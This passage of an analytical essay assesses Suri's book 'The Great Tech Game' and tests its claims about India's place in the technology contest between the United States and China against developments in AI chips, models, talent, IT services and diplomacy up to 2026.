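Chopra also wanted to know where India stands now and where it will stand in ten or twenty years. Suri makes no such projection in the passages that 5 Dariya News quotes. He could fairly reply that he never promised one, since he writes that he "cannot claim to have all the answers" and wants to start a deeper conversation. But his publisher promised a "coherent framework" and a roadmap, and a country can't plan very well without some estimate of where it stands and how far it has to go.

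The telegraph excerpt is a reasonable test of the "information dump" charge. Suri packs it with facts. Besides the cable-cutting of 1914 and 1917, he includes an American officer's speech to the Naval War College in 1900, Japan's Pacific cable of 1906, and Winston Churchill's 1945 statement that the codebreakers of Bletchley Park had decided the war. He could have cut some of these without losing much.

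But the excerpt does contain an argument, which moves from reliance on the telegraph to fear of Britain and then to rival networks. Suri explains how a technology changed the behaviour of states, so Chopra's phrase "little or no analysis" does not describe this part of the book.

It better describes the excerpt's ending, where Suri turns to the present. He gives China one sentence, calling its Digital Silk Road "not surprising" given this history, and does not compare the two cases. The obvious questions are how much of today's network Chinese firms control and how easily their customers could switch to another supplier. One Goodreads reader lists further sections on modern technology silk routes and undersea fibre-optic cables, where such a comparison would belong.

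Chopra calls the geopolitical analysis "consistently superficial" and wanted a detailed account of how AI will change the balance between the United States and China, and whether the two will go to war. "Consistently" is too strong, because Suri's discussion of digital swing states and his comparison with Nixon's approach to China are serious attempts at explanation, even if the parallel with the 1970s is imperfect. He does not predict in either excerpt which power will win. Chopra was writing three years after publication and judged the book largely by what it contributes on AI, but Suri's subject was wider. In Gupte's summary, AI is one of several sources of power, alongside quantum computing, biotechnology and semiconductors.

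## How the thesis has fared since AI's rise

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nine months after *The Great Tech Game* came out, and AI soon became the technology that governments compete over most openly. Events since then are a harder test of Suri's ideas than the historical examples in his book, which he chose himself.

### Suri's 2025 paper on AI

In *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, a paper for Carnegie India, Suri (2025) asks whether India can compete in AI or will keep a minor role. In March 2024, the Indian cabinet had approved about $1.3 billion over five years for the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme. The mission's plan lists seven layers of an "AI stack": compute (the specialised chips and data centres that AI models need), data, talent, research, capital, algorithms and applications. Suri argues that the government has worked mainly on compute and, to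 some extent, on models for Indian languages, and has neglected talent, data and research.

Suri has changed his mind about talent. In 2022 he told StratNews Global that India had plenty of it. He now sorts AI workers into three tiers (researchers, developers, and people who use existing tools) and writes that most of India's are in the lowest. Many of the most promising students go to the United States or Europe for graduate school and stay there to work. According to MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which he cites, almost 20 per cent of top Indian AI researchers stayed in India in 2022, compared with almost none in 2019. Suri takes this as a sign that India can keep such people. It probably can keep more of them, but about four in five were still leaving, and two years of data are weak evidence of a trend.

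Suri's figures on Indian research are bleak. India spends about 0.6 per cent of its GDP on all research and development, while innovation-focused countries typically spend 3 to 4 per cent. Indian industry pays for about 36 per cent of the total, compared with roughly 70 per cent in the United States. India ranked fourth in the world for AI publications between 2010 and 2019, but fifteenth for citations, and eighth for AI patents between 2002 and 2019. These rankings predate the current AI boom, so they are a poor guide to Indian research today.

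More recently, the Indian government budgeted roughly $515 million for AI infrastructure and $110 million for its first three centres of excellence in AI, or about $7 million a year for each centre. Suri doubts that this is enough to attract the best researchers, give them computing power and buy the data they need.

The shortage of data is partly of India's own making. Foreign platforms hold most of the data that Indians produce online, but Indian port and toll-booth records also sit in separate systems where start-ups can't easily use them. Sarvam AI, a well-funded Indian start-up, has had to train its models on synthetic (computer-generated) data. India built and kept control of UPI, one of the public platforms Suri praised in 2022, but he now lists UPI transactions among the data that Indian AI companies cannot get.

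Compute had no place of its own among the five components that Suri named in 2022. He could have filed it under technology or capital, but a government using his list as a guide would not have known to buy chips. Capital, which he also counted as an Indian strength in 2022, now looks weaker. In Open Magazine's *Innovation Street*, his column on the 2025 budget, he notes that venture capital investment in Indian technology start-ups fell sharply after 2021–22 and that the start-ups have relied largely on foreign money. He welcomes a new government fund of 10,000 crore rupees, a little over $1 billion, to back start-ups, partly because it will help Indian venture firms. (Suri runs a venture firm himself.)

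The figures make the paper easier to check than the 2022 plan. Like the plan, it lacks clear priorities, since Suri does not rank his twenty-one recommendations. He does, however, suggest research fields where India has an advantage or a particular need, such as vaccine discovery, drug design and crop management.

### Later articles and podcasts

A week later, in *Learning from DeepSeek, honing India's AI strategy* (2025), Suri responded to DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose R1 model had just competed with American ones at a much lower training cost. He wanted India to back open-source AI, which anyone may use and modify, because closed systems would deepen its dependence on foreign companies. The discussion in India was about getting more chips and building a national language model, but Suri thought these were not the most important steps.

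In his Open Magazine column, Suri makes a much bolder claim, that no country in the last century or two has become developed without becoming a "tech nation". New Zealand grew rich largely by exporting farm products and never led the world in technology, so the claim is wrong if a tech nation has to be a technological leader. It is probably right if a tech nation only has to use technology widely, but then it supports Ding's argument about diffusion more than Suri's hope of a place in the "Circle of Five".

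Since then Suri has mostly been interviewing other people. He made his 2026 series *AI Futures* with India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which had arranged the IndiaAI Mission's chip purchases, so the series is unlikely to contain his harshest criticism of the government. According to the notes for one episode, with the computer scientist Mausam, India produces 16 per cent of the world's AI talent but only about 2 per cent of its research. The second figure is hard to reconcile with India's fourth place in publications, unless it counts only leading work.

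In his other series, *The Great Tech Game Podcast*, Suri largely takes the "US-China duopoly in AI" for granted and asks how countries like India can still lead. One guest, the investor Kanwal Rekhi, challenged the usual view of brain drain and suggested that Indians who left for the United States have become a "brain trust" for India. Suri's paper counts them as a loss. Both views may be right, since a founder in California can invest in Bengaluru but is not there to train its researchers.

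### Idle chips and home-built models

Suri thought the Indian government was concentrating on the wrong shortage by focusing on compute. Events have since tested that view. He would have been wrong if Indian companies and researchers had quickly put every new chip to work and produced leading models.

Bhandari's *Build, Not Buy* (2026) reports that by late 2025 India had assembled around 38,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, against an original target of 10,000. The government plans to add another 20,000, according to IANS's *India Urged to Build Strategic AI Agency, Not Just Autonomy* (2026). But in October 2026 the American research firm Rhodium Group concluded in *Hyperscaler Heaven?* that India is building computing capacity faster than it can use it, describing that capacity as "severely underutilized at home", even at subsidised rates.

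This supports Suri's view that chips were not the main shortage, though he may have been wrong about what was. Rhodium blames weak domestic demand for AI, which suggests that Indian businesses are slow to adopt it. Suri is mostly concerned with researchers and training data. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) also consider wider adoption a more immediate concern for India than frontier AI, which is again closer to Ding's position.

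Bhandari, who writes for Carnegie India, objects instead that most of the government's recent white papers on AI treat compute only as something to buy, not build. He prefers the approach of India's semiconductor mission, which published few plans and attracted factories. Micron's assembly and test plant in Gujarat and Tata's packaging plant in Assam are both close to commercial production. Even so, building factories does not free India from foreign suppliers. Micron is American, and Tata's planned chip factory at Dholera relies on a Taiwanese partner and Dutch machines.

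Some of the subsidised compute has produced results. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in early 2026, Sarvam released two language models that it had trained on this compute and that anyone may use (Carnegie India, 2026). *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*, Digital Watch's summary of the company's keynote, says one model has 105 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) and credits the company's work to a team of only fifteen young engineers. Sarvam says its models beat comparable open-source ones. If they do, a small team of good engineers with enough chips can build competitive models, which is a point in favour of the government's spending on compute.

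*Can India shake off the label of being 'shorted by AI'?* (Lan, 2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says Indian media have since reported a newer series of government-backed models called Chariot-1. None of these efforts has given India a lead. Rhodium Group writes that India's attempts to build frontier models from scratch have "run into walls". ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, asks whether building foundation models is a strategic necessity for India or a premature ambition, and explores a middle path between self-reliance and adapting other developers' models.

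Foreign customers are expected to use most of India's new data centres. Investors have committed more than $300 billion to them in a year, partly because of a twenty-year tax holiday and low construction costs. Suri wanted India to move from labour arbitrage to owning technology, but hosting other countries' computers on cheap land with a tax break looks more like the former. Rhodium Group also expects local opposition to grow, because state governments have justified their incentives by promising jobs that data centres can't provide.

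### Technology as an arena of rivalry

Suri's broadest claim is that technology is a main arena of rivalry between states. That claim would look wrong if the United States and China had left AI to ordinary trade, or if other disputes had become much more important than technology.

Neither happened. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 it announced limits on sales to many other countries. Suri feared these would delay India's purchases, but the Trump administration withdrew them that May. Lan, citing the think tank Observer Research Foundation America, writes that the White House has since applied export controls to AI models as well, blocking foreign access to new ones from the American company Anthropic.

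China has imposed its own export controls on materials that technology industries need. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, and in April 2025 it extended licensing to seven rare earth elements.

These events fit Suri's claim well, but it was a safe claim because the contest was already under way. The United States had taken strict measures against Chinese technology firms by the time he was writing. Expert opinion has also moved toward his view. *A U.S.-India Partnership for the AI Age* (Bajraktari and Jaishankar, 2026) calls AI "the primary theater of 21st-century strategic competition", and in the IANS report Nirupama Rao, a former Indian foreign secretary, expects AI to shape military, industrial and diplomatic power. This agreement shows how widely people now share the view, but it is not independent evidence that the view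 is correct.

The stronger version of the thesis, in which technology outweighs other kinds of power, has fared less well. India depends on China for critical inputs as it tries to become an alternative manufacturing base, and Rhodium Group reports that Beijing is obstructing this effort and could obstruct it further. Suri assigns this sort of choke point to the old trading game, but technology industries are exposed to it because they need physical supplies too.

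### Concentration in a few countries

Suri also expects power to concentrate in a few countries, leaving the rest at risk of digital colonialism. In his 2025 paper, he warned of a "Second Great Divergence" between countries that have AI and countries that don't. His prediction would be weaker if a third country had built models as good as the American and Chinese ones. Cheap access to good models everywhere would also weaken it, because a country has less to fear from a supplier that can't cut it off.

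No third country has caught up with the United States and China. Joshi (2026) writes in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, dominate both the leading models and the infrastructure behind them. She cites a count by the Center for a New American Security in which the American company Nvidia supplied the GPUs for 52 per cent of the infrastructure projects it tracked worldwide. In GZERO Media's *India's AI power play*, Rudra Chaudhuri, who moderated the 2022 discussion of Suri's book, says that India is far from being a technological superpower, but he sees an opening for it in a "second-tier space" below the United States and China.

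Access to AI has spread much further than the ability to produce it. Chinese companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The best of them have generally trailed the leading closed models by only months. An Indian company can therefore use something close to the best AI for the cost of running it, and nobody can take back a copy the company has already downloaded.

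India's restrictions on DeepSeek reflect this difference. Carnegie India explains that they applied to the services hosted in China, and the main worry was Indian data on Chinese servers. A company that runs a downloaded model in Mumbai avoids that problem. Rhodium Group thinks Chinese models are an attractive basis for India's own AI development.

Of recent developments, open-weight models fit Suri's 2022 warnings least well. He compared technology firms' behaviour to a land-grab, but companies in one of the two leading powers now give away some of their most valuable products. His 2025 advice to back open source takes account of this. The danger is smaller but remains, because India still depends on foreign companies for new models, and those companies could stop releasing them.

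India has also been spreading its dependence across more partners. In February 2026 the Emirati state technology group G42 agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with Emirati money and American chips, under Indian rules that require its data to stay in the country. Joshi thinks complete self-sufficiency is unrealistic for most nations and that arrangements like this offer an alternative to relying on Washington or Beijing. By Suri's test of ownership, India gains little beyond control of the data, and it still relies on the United States for the chips.

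### Cheap talent and India's IT services

Suri argued in 2022 that India could not prosper for long by selling cheap engineering labour. The argument is more urgent now that AI can do much of the routine coding that Indian companies sell. A fall in those companies' sales or jobs would strengthen his case, but he would be wrong if they kept growing and hiring as before.

Sales have grown so far. Nasscom, the Indian IT industry's association, estimated that IT services could grow 6 per cent in 2026 to $315 billion, according to The Core's *Markets take a fresh AI hit*. Lan cites Reserve Bank of India data showing that software service exports rose 8.2 per cent to $221.4 billion in the 2025–26 financial year.

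But Lan also cites Nasscom data showing a net loss of 1,427 jobs in the third quarter of the 2026 financial year, probably October to December 2025, and calls it the sharpest contraction since early in the previous financial year. That is still a tiny loss for an industry in which foreign corporations' own Indian offices alone employ over 1.9 million people, according to figures in Suri's paper.

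Growth in outsourcing used to bring hiring with it. If exports can rise by 8 per cent while employment stays flat, the companies may survive AI quite well and still stop providing jobs for new graduates. Lan argues that much of the growth is going into profits and shareholder payouts when it should be funding adjustment to AI. In his paper, Suri urges the same companies to draw on their healthy balance sheets to fund AI research. He also wants AI to make Indian workers more productive without replacing them, which will be difficult if foreign clients are paying for fewer hours.

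Falling share prices are weaker evidence, because they reflect what investors fear will happen. AI could also bring India's IT companies more work. Rhodium Group sees them as a route by which American AI could reach businesses around the world, since Indian engineers can install and adapt it at a lower cost. India would then be able to sell cheap talent for longer than Suri expected. But American companies would own the models, so India would still be earning fees on other people's technology, which was Suri's original complaint.

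### India and the United States

In 2022 Suri wrote that India had moved "quite deep into the US camp". A serious dispute with Washington tested that judgement in 2025, when the United States raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil. If India had then reopened its market to Chinese technology or abandoned its American partnerships, Suri's judgement would seem to have held only while relations were friendly.

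India did mend some ties with Beijing, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited China that August for the first time in seven years, but the American partnership survived. By May 2026, Bajraktari and Jaishankar were calling the dispute a "tense episode" of the previous year and saying that no bilateral relationship mattered more for AI. India's technology partnerships now include Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Navigating an era of tech disruption* (2026). The dispute did not prove Suri wrong, though it could have done so more easily than any other event since 2022.

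Rhodium Group goes further than Suri did and considers India central to the American strategy of exporting AI before China can offer a complete alternative. The United States needs more computing capacity than it has at home, and India has a surplus. India has also shown it is willing to use national security powers against Chinese technology firms. Rhodium concludes that a country which hosts foreign computers and deploys foreign models "cannot be neutral in this geopolitical climate", whatever its government says about non-alignment.

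That conclusion seems too strong, partly because of Rhodium's other findings. Chinese developers are short of compute and may rent it in India, because American export controls don't fully cover remote use. India's factories also need Chinese inputs. India has been signing agreements elsewhere, too. Mohan Kumar, who was on the 2022 panel about Suri's book, called the new free trade agreement with the European Union the "mother of all trade deals" on Carnegie India's podcast *Interpreting India*. In *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*, Xavier thinks India could anchor a democratic alternative to China's technology model, a larger role than being an American partner.

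Rhodium Group itself expects India's alignment to depend partly on what Washington offers, including stable tariffs, a share of allied production and reliable access to the best AI models. India has therefore kept some of the bargaining power of a digital swing state. Access to models may be the hardest offer to guarantee, since Lan reports that the restrictions on Anthropic's models have already made Indians doubt Washington's reliability.
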